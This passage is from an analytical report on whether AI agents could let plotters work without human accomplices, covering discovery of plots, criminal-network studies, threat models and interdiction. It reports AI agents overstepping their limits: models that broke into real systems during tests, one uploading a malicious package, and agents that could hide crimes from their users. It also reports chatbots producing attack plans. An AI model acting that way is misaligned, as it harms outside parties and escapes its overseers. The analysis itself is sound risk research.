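Open-weight models also remain less capable than the best hosted ones. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. The test measures only hacking, and one test is not enough to estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind. But someone using Kimi K3 would have about 15 steps left to complete, rather than the three or four left by the best hosted systems, and so would need more skill or more help from others.

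Plotters therefore face the efficiency-security trade-off again when they choose a model. They can use a stronger one that a company may be watching, or a weaker one in private. This choice is likely to become easier over time, because open-weight models keep improving, even if they always trail the best hosted ones, and many plots need much less than the best model available.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

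An obedient agent can also cause trouble by pursuing its task further than its user intended. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

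Other companies have had the same problem as Anthropic. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

A perfectly obedient agent would close the gap in Shapiro's model between what a leader wants and what an operative does. These incidents suggest that some of the gap would remain, because the agents misjudged their situation and kept going. They did not act from a grudge or a taste for violence, as human operatives might.

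Such an agent could endanger a plotter in the same way as an impulsive accomplice. It might enter systems he had not chosen and give their owners a reason to investigate. Using an open-weight model would not protect him, because the traces would be on other people's computers. We cannot infer from the incidents how often this would happen outside a test, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real.

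### What this implies for the shared risk

In the earlier example of eight plotters, r was the chance that AI agents' records expose a lone user, and agents became the riskier choice once r passed about 30%. Estimates of r should include the chance that the agent's own actions expose him, for instance through an intrusion that alerts a victim, as well as the chance that a provider flags him and somebody then stops him.

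Suppose that the agent's conduct carries a 5% risk, and that a provider flags half of all plotters. If half of those flags led the authorities to stop the plot, r would be

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)(1 − 0.05) = 29%

The table adds the plotter's own 5% risk. All the figures are again invented.

| How the plotter uses agents | r | Total risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, and the provider never tells the police | 5% | 10% |
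| Hosted model, and half of the flags stop the plot | 29% | 32% |
| Hosted model, and four fifths of the flags stop the plot | 43% | 46% |
| Open-weight model on his own machine | 5% | 10% |

A provider that detects plotters but only bans them leaves them as well hidden as a private model would. If providers detected no more plotters but reported more of those they found, a lone user of agents would go from much less likely to be exposed than the group of eight, whose risk was 34%, to clearly more likely. On these numbers, the failure in the Tumbler Ridge case came in the response to detection, where improvement would matter most.

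Open-weight models limit how much such improvements can achieve. A plotter who used one privately could take on five accomplices, each with the usual 5% risk, and face a total risk of about 30%. That is slightly less than the 32% he would face working alone with a hosted model if half the plots its provider flagged were stopped. If hosted models become much riskier to use, we should expect some plotters to switch to weaker open-weight models and recruit more people to make up the difference. Providers' screening could therefore expose plotters to informers again, even if it didn't catch them itself.

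A company can change r for all its users at once, whereas the risk from an accomplice depends on that person's loyalty and luck. OpenAI now says it would report the account that it banned, but did not report, in June 2025. A plotter cannot easily tell where the threshold for reporting is, and an estimate of r from last year's cases may reflect a policy that has since changed.

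## How plots are discovered and disrupted today

In the United States, the police stop many terrorist plots with the help of informants and undercover officers, who often pose as the accomplice a plotter is looking for. If plotters could use AI agents instead of human accomplices, the police would have fewer chances to do this. How much that would hurt their work depends on how they find plots now and how well they already do against people who plot alone.

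### How foiled plots came to light

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Fifteen failed during the attempt, and the plotters called off another nine. For the remaining 24, public information about the cause was insufficient or conflicting.

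Of the 128 plots that outsiders stopped, 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover officers or tips from the public helped stop 66 of these, about three quarters. Intercepted communications or online monitoring played a part in 11, and chance encounters with alert officers in eight. In December 1999, for instance, a customs agent became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, the would-be "Millennium bomber", as he tried to enter the country. Other police work helped in six cases, including one in which a gas station robbery led officers to the plotters. Human sources helped less often abroad, in 14 of 39 foiled plots.

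Dahl's largest category mixes two kinds of discovery. An undercover officer learns about a plot because a plotter lets him in, while a member of the public may only have seen something odd. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) separates the two. It examines 86 plots from 1999 to 2009, 68 of them foiled, and records the first clue that reached the authorities. In 12 of the foiled plots, someone had asked an undercover officer or informant to take part. In another 12, a member of the public reported a specific plot. Linking scattered records, or "connecting the dots", triggered the full investigation in only three.

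A newer dataset covers only jihadist plots. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, examines 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 82% were foiled at least in part. The main reason was surveillance in 36% of the foiled cases, informants in 29%, tips from the community in 14%, intervention on the spot in 13%, separate investigations in 4% and tips from family in 3%.

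Surveillance looks much more important here than in Dahl's figures, where intercepts helped to foil 12% of domestic plots. Some of the difference may be because these data cover a later period, when more extremists were posting online. But surveillance can also mean watching a suspect in person, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

### Lone plotters and groups

Strom and colleagues attributed 35 of the 86 plots they studied to lone plotters. Nearly 30% of these reached the stage of an attack, compared with 16% of the plots by groups. So the authorities failed almost twice as often against lone plotters, but still stopped about 70% of their plots. Large organisations carried out 20% of their plots and small groups 11%, so the number of people involved is not the only thing that matters.

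Two thirds of the jihadist plots in the newer dataset had one plotter, and another sixth had two. Yet START classified only 14% of the plots as the work of true "lone wolves", who had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators or people they took for fellow believers. Many people who plotted alone had therefore been in contact with someone else, and in some cases that person was working for the government.

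Among the definite or possible lone wolves, 63% had some success, which appears to mean 12 people out of 19. Only 25 of all 121 plots had any success, so this group would account for about half of the successful plots.

The definition exaggerates the contrast, however. If an undercover officer befriends a man who has been plotting alone, the man no longer counts as a lone wolf, because he has met someone he takes for a fellow believer. His plot will probably fail. Those still counted as lone wolves are disproportionately the ones no officer reached in time. So the 63% is a poor estimate of how often people who start out alone succeed, but it is some evidence that police have trouble with people who never try to meet anyone.

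### Missing plots and disputed stings

All these figures omit plots that nobody discovered and successes that intelligence agencies have kept secret. An informant's work often becomes public at a trial, whereas an intercept may stay classified, so open sources probably overstate how much informants contribute compared with electronic surveillance. Dahl also looked only at failed plots, and notes that informants may have been just as close to some plots that succeeded. Strom and colleagues found that there had been earlier clues in seven of the 18 attacks they studied, but that nobody had fully pursued them in four of those seven.

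The share of plots foiled can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Strom and his co-authors left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the police had stopped beforehand. Including them would have cut the share from about 80% to less than a third. Police give such attacks lower priority, so the attacks are a poor guide to how often plots to kill are foiled. These attacks still suggest that the 80% reflects a great deal of police effort as well as mistakes by plotters.

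Some of the plots in the data might never have existed without police stings. START identified 61 plots that came to light when the plotters first communicated their intentions. Twelve of these reached the final stage, and in most of the twelve, undercover officers supplied fake or disabled weapons and waited for the suspect to use them. Critics call some stings entrapment, meaning that the government persuaded someone to commit a crime he was not already inclined to commit.

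Even without a sting, officials may describe a case as a foiled plot when nobody was planning an attack. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, attended an al-Qaeda training camp in 2001, and the government presented their arrest the next year as a major success. Dahl lists the case as a foiled plot but accepts that the men were not actively planning an attack when the FBI arrested them. He also cites a Syracuse University research centre, which found that only about one in five cases against people identified as international terrorists in the five years after 9/11 ended in a conviction.

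AI agents would hinder the police more if stings prevent real attacks, which is disputed. An undercover officer might offer to help a man who talks about violence but has no idea how to carry it out. If the man would otherwise do nothing, the sting prevents no attack, and the police would lose little if men like him turned to AI agents instead. If he would keep looking until he found real help, the sting may save lives, and an AI agent might give him that help. Critics who cite a suspect's incompetence as proof that he was harmless will have a weaker case if AI can make up for some of that incompetence.

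### What arrests do to a network

Arresting a lone plotter normally ends his plot, but a group can sometimes lose members and carry on. Morselli and Petit (2007) studied a drug importation network whose consignments the police seized without arresting the traffickers. The network became less centralised under this pressure.

Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, studied a network of traffickers who brought cocaine and hashish to Italy through Spain. Two Italian anti-mafia offices had been watching them. In June 2009, poor communication between the offices led to the arrest of a central member, called N3 in the study, while one office went on monitoring the other traffickers for another year.

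After the arrest, the average number of direct contacts per person fell from 4.6 to 3.2. High-ranking members stepped back from daily operations for a while, and messages later passed through longer chains of people. The network organised ten consignments in the seven months before the arrest, one in the next six and a half months, and three in the six and a half months after that.

People who become more careful can look less active in police records, so the real decline may have been smaller. Drug seizures may also have caused some of it. Berlusconi contrasts the case with a network that police watched but never directly targeted, which became more concerned with efficiency over time. The two cases suggest that traffickers give up efficiency for security only while they feel threatened.

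Simulations let researchers repeat an arrest many times and vary who goes to prison. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) combined a computer model with police intelligence data and found, unlike Berlusconi, that a network can become more efficient after police intervene. According to Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), a government summary of the research, this also makes the network more visible over time, so police who keep up the pressure get new chances to gather intelligence. The University of Amsterdam reports that more recent work with the Dutch police found that arresting key people can break up a network, but smaller, more organised groups then form.

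Berlusconi suspects that simulations underestimate how hard it is to replace someone the others trusted. If so, AI agents might make real networks behave more like simulated ones, because a group could replace a lost planner or bookkeeper without trusting a stranger. Agents would have been much less help in replacing N3, whose transport company owned the trucks that had carried the drugs. The network lost the use of those trucks and a group of suppliers he knew.

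### How the balance between efficiency and security affects recovery

Duxbury and Haynie simulated several kinds of criminal network under different police strategies and measured the immediate damage and each network's recovery time. Manzi and Calderoni conclude from that study that security makes a network harder to damage but slower to adapt. They test the idea in more detail with their own simulation, using court records of a cocaine-dealing clan in Naples.

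The simulated organisation starts with 44 members, who buy, package and sell cocaine for up to five years. The "efficient" version buys more, recruits more freely and attracts more police attention than the "secure" version, which is choosier about deals and people. Without any major police operation, about 85% of the efficient organisations last five years, compared with fewer than half of the secure ones. Nearly all those that collapse do so because they run out of money, though arrests often start the decline.

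In one experiment, the police arrest the same share of members in every organisation after two years. The table gives the share of organisations still active at the end of the five years:

| Members arrested | Efficient organisations | Secure organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 17% |
| 20% | 36% | 15% |
| 40% | 19% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% | 12% |

In one experiment, efficient organisations do better than secure ones unless the police arrest most of the group. In a second experiment, police operations against efficient organisations are more frequent, earlier and larger. Efficient organisations then do better only when the police arrest about 10% of members in each operation, in which case roughly 26% of efficient organisations survive, compared with 21% of secure ones. At higher arrest rates, secure organisations do better.

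This advantage depends on the researchers' assumption that secure organisations have a lower risk of police attention, which is not a result of the model. The results also compare only moderately secure and moderately efficient organisations. In preliminary runs, the most secure organisations nearly always collapsed, while only about a fifth of the most efficient ones did, even under intensive enforcement. The simulation therefore supports the claim that neither moderate strategy is always best, but it does not show that heavy policing generally favours secrecy.

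Manzi and Calderoni also assume that police arrest people at random, which has some empirical support. In *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020) found that real arrests in an online child abuse ring had about the same effect on its connections as removing members at random.

Arrests may do less damage if software fills some of a group's roles. van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*, model a crime that pays only if someone fills every one of R roles, such as production, distribution and management. If half the people available for each role are willing, a participant can expect to gain only when

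cost / benefit < 1/2^(R − 1)

With three roles, the cost has to stay below a quarter of the benefit. If an AI agent reliably filled one role, leaving two for people, the limit would rise to half. The model also predicts that an established organisation can survive penalties that would have stopped it from forming, because its members already have partners. If an agent filled a role, the police could not remove that role by arrest, though they might be able to cut off the agent.

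A person who works alone with AI agents has nobody to continue the plan if he is arrested. The earlier example of eight plotters, each with a 5% yearly risk of exposure, assumed that exposing one of them exposed the plot. If the group could lose any one member and continue, it would fail only when two or more were exposed, and its yearly risk of failure would drop from 34% to about 6%. A lone user with the same 5% personal risk, plus 5% from his agents' records, would face a 10% risk. AI agents therefore offer the greatest gain in secrecy where one arrest would ruin the plan. One arrest is more likely to ruin a plot for a single attack than a drug business, which can often replace the person and the lost consignment.

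### Which discoveries need an accomplice

The first clues recorded by Strom and colleagues give a rough idea of how many discoveries depended on a plotter's dealings with other people:

| First clue | Foiled plots | Whose involvement produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The plotter approached an undercover officer or informant | 12 | Someone the plotter wanted to work with |
| The plotter looked for partners or a plot to join online | 3 | Someone the plotter wanted to work with |
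| Links to known suspects, or earlier attacks on property | 17 | Often other extremists, but sometimes only the plotter |
| A member of the public reported a specific plot | 12 | An associate who talked, or a bystander |
| Someone noticed suspicious activity | 10 | Usually a bystander or an official |
| The police were investigating another crime | 12 | Sometimes nobody but the plotter and the police |
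| The plotter threatened the target | 2 | Only the plotter and the target |

Plotters' search for partners produced the first clue in 15 of the 68 foiled plots, or 22%. If all the tips and links to other suspects or attacks also depended on associates, the total would be 44, or 65%. The true share is probably between these figures. At least 24 discoveries, about a third, did not obviously need an accomplice. Without the first clue, investigators might still have found some plots through a later one.

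Contact within a group should give the police another chance to discover a plot shortly before an attack. The military research described earlier found that the networks behind 11 attacks became more connected as the attack approached, and Berlusconi links this to the need to coordinate. If a plotter let AI agents do the coordinating, contact between people would not rise in this way. But the police may lose little from this in plots like those in the START data. Of 114 plots with enough information, 61 were discovered when someone communicated an intention and 30 during the attack itself. Only 20 were discovered between those stages, while plotters were obtaining what they needed, training or settling the plan. Increased contact may matter more for groups that the police are already watching.

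Software can replace unwitting helpers as well as accomplices. In January 2006, a group of men took a videotape to an electronics shop in New Jersey to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee saw men on the tape firing what he thought were automatic rifles, discussed it with his family that evening, and reported it the next day. The investigation led to the conviction of five men for conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix. The group needed the shop to copy the tape, but people can now easily do this themselves.

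After the employee's report, according to Dahl, the FBI sent an informant to befriend the men, later added a second to check on the first, and watched the group for 15 months before arresting them. If the suspect had been one man who trusted nobody and discussed his plans only with an AI agent, the same report might have reached the FBI, but an informant would have had much more trouble getting close to him. Police who learn of a lone plotter from a bystander may therefore need another way to find out what he intends.

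Police can also gather evidence through searches, which don't depend on an accomplice. Strom and colleagues found that searches connected with criminal investigations produced the evidence for a full investigation in 14 of the 68 foiled plots. These searches often uncovered weapons or the materials for making them, but in none of the 68 plots was a report of such a stockpile the first clue. A lone plotter who used AI agents for everything else would still have to obtain physical supplies for many kinds of attack, but in these cases police found the supplies only after something else prompted a search.

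## What changes in threat models for catastrophic misuse

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and what could stop them. Police discover many plots through the people a plotter brings in, so a threat model for AI misuse should consider how many people an attacker still needs and how likely they are to give him away. Most published threat models focus on how much an AI model would help a particular kind of attacker.

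### How threat models sort attackers

AI companies describe the threats they worry about in documents that Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls frontier safety policies. In these policies, a company promises to take certain precautions, such as restricting a model to verified users, if tests show that the model has reached a given level of dangerous ability. Nearly all the policies set such levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

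The 2025 safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described attackers mainly by skill and resources. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered models that could help individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Its higher threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced state programmes. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered help for novices, meaning anyone with basic relevant training. Its higher threshold covered help for experts developing new threats, or a model that could complete the whole process without human involvement. Google DeepMind's policy referred to attackers with low to medium resources.

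Anthropic mentioned individuals and groups in the same phrase and treated them alike, and none of these thresholds accounted for the risk that accomplices will expose a plot. Tests based on them could therefore miss an important kind of help. Suppose an expert needs two assistants for routine work, and an AI agent lets him manage without them. A test of skill would show little uplift because he has learned nothing new, but he no longer needs to involve the two people most likely to report him. OpenAI's wording about a process without human involvement comes closest to covering this kind of substitution, but the expert's use of the agent would fall far short of it.

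Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or specify them inconsistently. He proposes that they describe the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. His description has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. He does not include the chance of discovery, although it depends on at least two of these attributes. A plot with more people or a longer timetable gives the authorities more opportunities to discover it.

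Broader classifications of AI risk also omit group size. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven dimensions, including whether anybody intends the harm and whether it involves one AI agent or several, but none covers the number of people in a plot. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts deliberate attempts to kill everyone by whether the intention lies with a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system, and a small group of friends with a shared plan does not fit easily into any of these categories.

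In the United States, government testing of AI models is organized by type of weapon. CTC Sentinel (2026) notes that the government's agreements with the major AI companies on testing before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It found no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In November the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, did test this. According to Juelich, it reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for attacks, including bombings in American cities. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as exotic ones and hire people who understand them. It appeals partly to the companies' self-interest, because a major attack could bring the heavy-handed regulation they want to avoid.

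Misjudging the type of attacker can have serious consequences. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, senior Bush administration officials discounted al-Qaeda before September 2001 because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. Agencies could now make a similar mistake by considering only established groups or only individuals.

### Attackers, capability and discovery

A simple formula brings the number of attackers and the chance of discovery into the same calculation as capability:

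expected successes = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of groups or individuals who intend a certain kind of attack during some period. The chance that one of them makes an attempt with the capability it needs is p, and d is the chance that somebody discovers such an attempt in time to stop it. The figures in this table are invented:

| Who intends the attack | N | p | d | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
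| Groups | 10 | 10% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Lone actors | 1,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Lone actors with better AI | 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1.0 |
| The same, but fewer of them | 100 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1 |
| The same 1,000, more often discovered | 1,000 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2 |

At first the groups are four times as dangerous as all the lone actors together. If AI agents raise a lone actor's chance of being capable from 0.01% to 0.2%, the lone actors together overtake the groups at 0.04% and end up five times as dangerous. Each lone actor still has only one fiftieth of a group's chance of being capable. If AI also doubled the groups' chance, to 20%, the groups' total would rise only to 0.4.

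When a plot has several steps, much smaller improvements at each step can combine to raise p twentyfold. If a plot has five steps and a lone actor has about a 16% chance of managing each, his chance of managing all five is 0.01%. Raising each chance to about 29% gives 0.2%. If AI could help with only three of the steps, because the other two required practised hands or a trusted position, it would have to raise his chance on each of those three to about 43% to get the same result.

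The last two rows show how easily the result changes. Nobody knows whether 100 or 1,000 people seriously intend a given kind of catastrophe, and that number alone determines whether the groups or the lone actors look more dangerous. We can't settle the value of p from the historical record either. With 1,000 lone actors and a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of no successful attack is 95% when p is 0.01%, and still 37% when p is 0.2%. A period without a successful attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower value of p.

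The formula also wrongly treats its three terms as independent. People capable of a difficult attack may be more discreet than average, in which case a value of d based on careless plotters is too high for them. More people may come to intend an attack once it looks possible. Replacing accomplices with agents changes both p and d, by amounts that depend on how closely the provider monitors the agents.

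Counting successes leaves out how much harm each one does. If a group's attack typically killed ten times as many people as a lone actor's, the groups' 0.2 expected successes would cause twice as many deaths as the lone actors' 1.0. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars among lesser powers would affect catastrophic terrorism, also splits expected harm into three parameters, including severity. It describes AI-assisted coordination as the most uncertain of the routes it covers, but a realistic possibility for raising all three parameters.

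### When ability and motive meet

The case for worrying about lone actors rests on an argument in Dario Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Killing very large numbers of people takes both ability and motive, and one person has rarely had both. People who can make a biological weapon have usually trained for years and have careers to lose, while those who most want to kill strangers are seldom so disciplined. If AI supplied the ability, someone with only the motive could carry out such an attack.

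Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50,000 people have the necessary skill and one person in a million has the motive. If skill and motive were unrelated, we would expect 0.05 people to have both, and fewer if training tends to go with a stable life. If AI extended the skill to 50 million people, we would expect 50 people to have both.

People with a motive but not the skill have traditionally got around this obstacle by looking for someone who has the skill, which risks exposure. Amodei's argument is therefore closely related to the argument that AI agents remove the need for accomplices, but it applies to people who would never have found one.

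One objection is that some people have already had both the ability and the motive, with less terrible results than the argument would suggest. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Amodei accepts that there are such exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo is harder to reconcile with the argument, because its biological programme failed even though the sect had trained scientists and wanted to kill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues instead that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. That would follow if Aum had mainly lacked instructions, but the sect also managed the programme badly, and better instructions would not have fixed that.

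Another objection is that AI supplies some kinds of ability much better than others. Novices who gained a great deal from AI on written biology problems showed no clear gain in the laboratory, so a motivated person might acquire an expert's knowledge and still be unable to carry out the work. This objection weakens as models get better at guiding practical tasks, and it hardly applies to hacking.

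*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* accepts the danger but disputes Amodei's remedy. Amodei relies heavily on training Claude to refuse, which does little about open-weight models. Many developers of these models include few safeguards, and users can train those away. If this is right, motivated people will gain the ability through models that Anthropic does not control, however well its own models behave.

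### Cyberattack, biological attack and seizure of power

The accomplices an attacker needs differ so much between kinds of catastrophe that no single view of AI agents fits them all.

A cyberattack mostly requires skill and digital labour. AI agents can supply much of both, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A hacker with a 0.2% chance of success against any one target would have a 63% chance of at least one success across 500 independent attempts. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a shift towards "quantity over quality" in hacking, which may raise the total risk from attackers with few resources even if none of their campaigns is as sophisticated as a state's. The view that agents remove the need for accomplices best fits extortion and other attacks on ordinary targets, although 500 attempts also give a provider and 500 targets a chance to notice something. The October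 2026 theft from Binance suggests that patient organisations, which can spend months acquiring access, still have the advantage against the best-defended targets.

The formula also misses some cyberattacks because it begins with people who intend harm. According to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, agents from four leading AI companies went rogue during 2026 and broke into hundreds of business and government systems. These breaches could happen without anyone intending them, but the formula predicts no harm when N is zero. A threat model for cyberattacks therefore has to treat accidents by AI agents separately.

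A biological attack depends on practical laboratory skill, physical presence and access to equipment and materials. On present evidence, the view that human help stays scarce fits best here. In an often-cited 2024 RAND exercise, teams playing hostile groups planned biological attacks, and those with a language model did little better than those without. Later work is less reassuring. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The top models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

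Those are only answers to questions, and somebody still has to do the laboratory work. AI may therefore replace the adviser in a biological plot before it replaces the people in the laboratory. That would help a small team with some training more than it would help a beginner. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such programmes already have laboratories and staff, so this doubt is weak evidence about individuals.

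A small change in p matters more for biological attacks than for most others because the possible harm is so large. A one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as an attack that is certain to kill 100. So someone can believe that the need for human help is still the main obstacle and also think that biological attacks deserve the most attention.

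Seizing power requires obedience, especially from soldiers and officials, more than it requires skill. N is very small because few people hold a position from which they could try, and their capability comes largely from that position. Discovery may also matter less, since a head of state could take many of the steps in public. A better model of this case would replace d with the chance that enough people refuse to cooperate. The view that AI agents remove the need for accomplices fits this case well only if institutions have already handed important work to AI systems that obey one person.

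Motives also change which attackers are most likely here. *AI Integrity*, which covers hidden loyalties and other tampering with AI systems, does not list ordinary cybercriminals among the most likely attackers, because they could make more money from extortion or from stealing a model. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates permanent worldwide totalitarianism as less plausible than a catastrophic war, though he describes his scores as initial intuitions. A coup in one country would require much less than worldwide totalitarianism, so his low score for the latter is weak evidence that coups are unlikely.

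### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. A pre-mortem imagines that something has gone wrong and works backwards to the likely causes. The paper's authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former members of Boko Haram. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

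Casper told Pazzanese that the group counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. He expects a very large AI-assisted attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

Lone actors have killed fewer than one person per attack on average, and even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight people killed and about 25 injured, would fall short of the threshold. The first major event would therefore need an exceptional lone actor, a group, or a method that does far more damage than guns usually do. A large increase in small attacks would not count, although it might kill more people in total. The threshold is easier to reach through financial losses. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took about $6.3 billion, far above the financial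 threshold, and their attack falls outside the definition only because its purpose was theft.

Casper's expectation about the model doesn't settle whether the attacker would be a lone plotter or a group. An open-weight model would suit a lone plotter who wants to avoid exposure, but groups can use one too, and can more easily afford the computers that the best ones need. Boko Haram's AI units used commercial models, so poor safeguards on closed models can benefit a large organisation too. If an attacker did use an open-weight model, investigators would still have to find out whether it had replaced accomplices or only advised people already working together.

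### Estimating harms without precedent

All these estimates lack data, because nobody has seen the events they concern. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make them that is borrowed from insurance. A federal terrorism insurance programme requires American insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario in 2024 described a bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and gave the time, place and wind direction so that each insurer could work out which customers would be affected.

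The proposal divides the work between people who should stay independent of one another. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost, and decision-makers receive a summary. The teams repeat the process, using the underwriters' questions to help improve the next scenarios. Independence seems sensible because someone who has spent weeks on a frightening scenario is poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

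The underlying model sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the last category into the second, where underwriters can price them. In its simplest form, the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, which arrive at random, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters thought that a certain attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, they would put the expected loss at $200 million a year. An analyst who used only past events would put it at zero. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem.

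The method can reduce fear as well as complacency. Each additional step that has to go right for the attacker makes a plot less likely, even though a vivid story tends to seem likely. An underwriter who sees all the steps can price the risk accordingly. The method would also be a good way to study accomplices. A team could write the same plot twice, once with eight people and once with one person and AI agents, and ask underwriters to judge capability, discovery and damage for each. The difference between the two sets of estimates would be the effect of replacing people with AI agents, which the companies' thresholds leave out.

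The underwriters know what the buildings are worth and whom they insure in the case of the bomb in Atlanta, but for a lone plotter with AI agents they would still have to estimate p and d with the same uncertainty as everyone else. A precise dollar figure could hide that uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach cannot remove this kind of ambiguity. Its advantage is that people have to state their assumptions, so that others can dispute them and later scenarios can correct them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the federal government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks, as it already does for terrorism.

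## Which interdiction methods work against a plot with few people

Interdiction means stopping a plot before it succeeds, by detecting it, arresting the plotters or denying them something they need. Most methods depend on finding a member of the plot, a bystander who has noticed it, a record it has left or a material it requires. When a plotter replaces accomplices with AI agents, there are fewer members to find and often more records, but the chance that a bystander notices and the need for materials change much less.

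| Method | What it depends on finding | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Informants and undercover officers | A member who trusts or recruits others | Police, during planning |
| Plea bargains | A member willing to testify | Prosecutors, after an arrest |
| Leniency for the first to confess | A member who fears that another will confess | That member, at any time |
| Removing a leader | The member on whom the others depend | Police, once they know the group's structure |
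| Tips | A bystander | Relatives, acquaintances or strangers, when they notice something |
| Provider screening and referral | A record | AI companies, while the plotter uses a model |
| Identity checks | A record | AI and computing companies, before they give access |
| AI agent identifiers | A record | Online services, when an agent does business with them |
| Payment controls | A record | Banks and exchanges, when money moves |
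| Screening of orders | A material | Suppliers, before delivery |

### Methods that need a second person

Everyone who works with a plotter is a possible informant, so a lone plotter has no accomplice who might inform on him unless he looks for company. Many lone plotters do, and some unknowingly contact an undercover officer. AI agents won't stop people from wanting approval or friendship, but plotters who only want practical help will have less reason to approach anyone if an agent can provide it.

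The police might adapt by secretly providing plotters' tools instead of posing as accomplices. Until 2021 the FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called ANOM, and the messages that criminals sent through it led to more than 800 arrests. An AI service run in the same way could attract people who distrust the large providers. Critics would call it entrapment, and their argument would be stronger if the service gave its users real help.

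Competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels by promising immunity or a lighter penalty to the first member who confesses. The offer works because each member fears that another will confess first. Suppose that a conspirator would get one year in prison if he confessed first, ten if somebody else did, and none if everyone stayed silent. He does better to confess if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that someone else will. If each of the others has a 2% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one will is about 13% with seven others and 6% with three, so he does better to confess in the larger group and stay silent in the smaller one. The members of a small group that uses AI agents may therefore feel safe enough to ignore an offer that would have led someone in a larger group to confess.

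Plea bargains are also weak against a lone plotter, because he has nobody to testify against. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI agent might hide its crimes even from its user, so that the user could plausibly deny knowing about them. Prosecutors would then learn little from him even if he wanted to cooperate.

Removing a leader works when the others depend on him, as the Italian traffickers depended on N3 and his trucks. Arresting a lone plotter ends his plot, but the police cannot find him by following the contacts of people they already know. In an organisation, removing a leader should still work if he supplies trust or access, but it may work less well if he mainly coordinates, since an AI agent could take over that job.

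### Whether AI makes human sources more valuable

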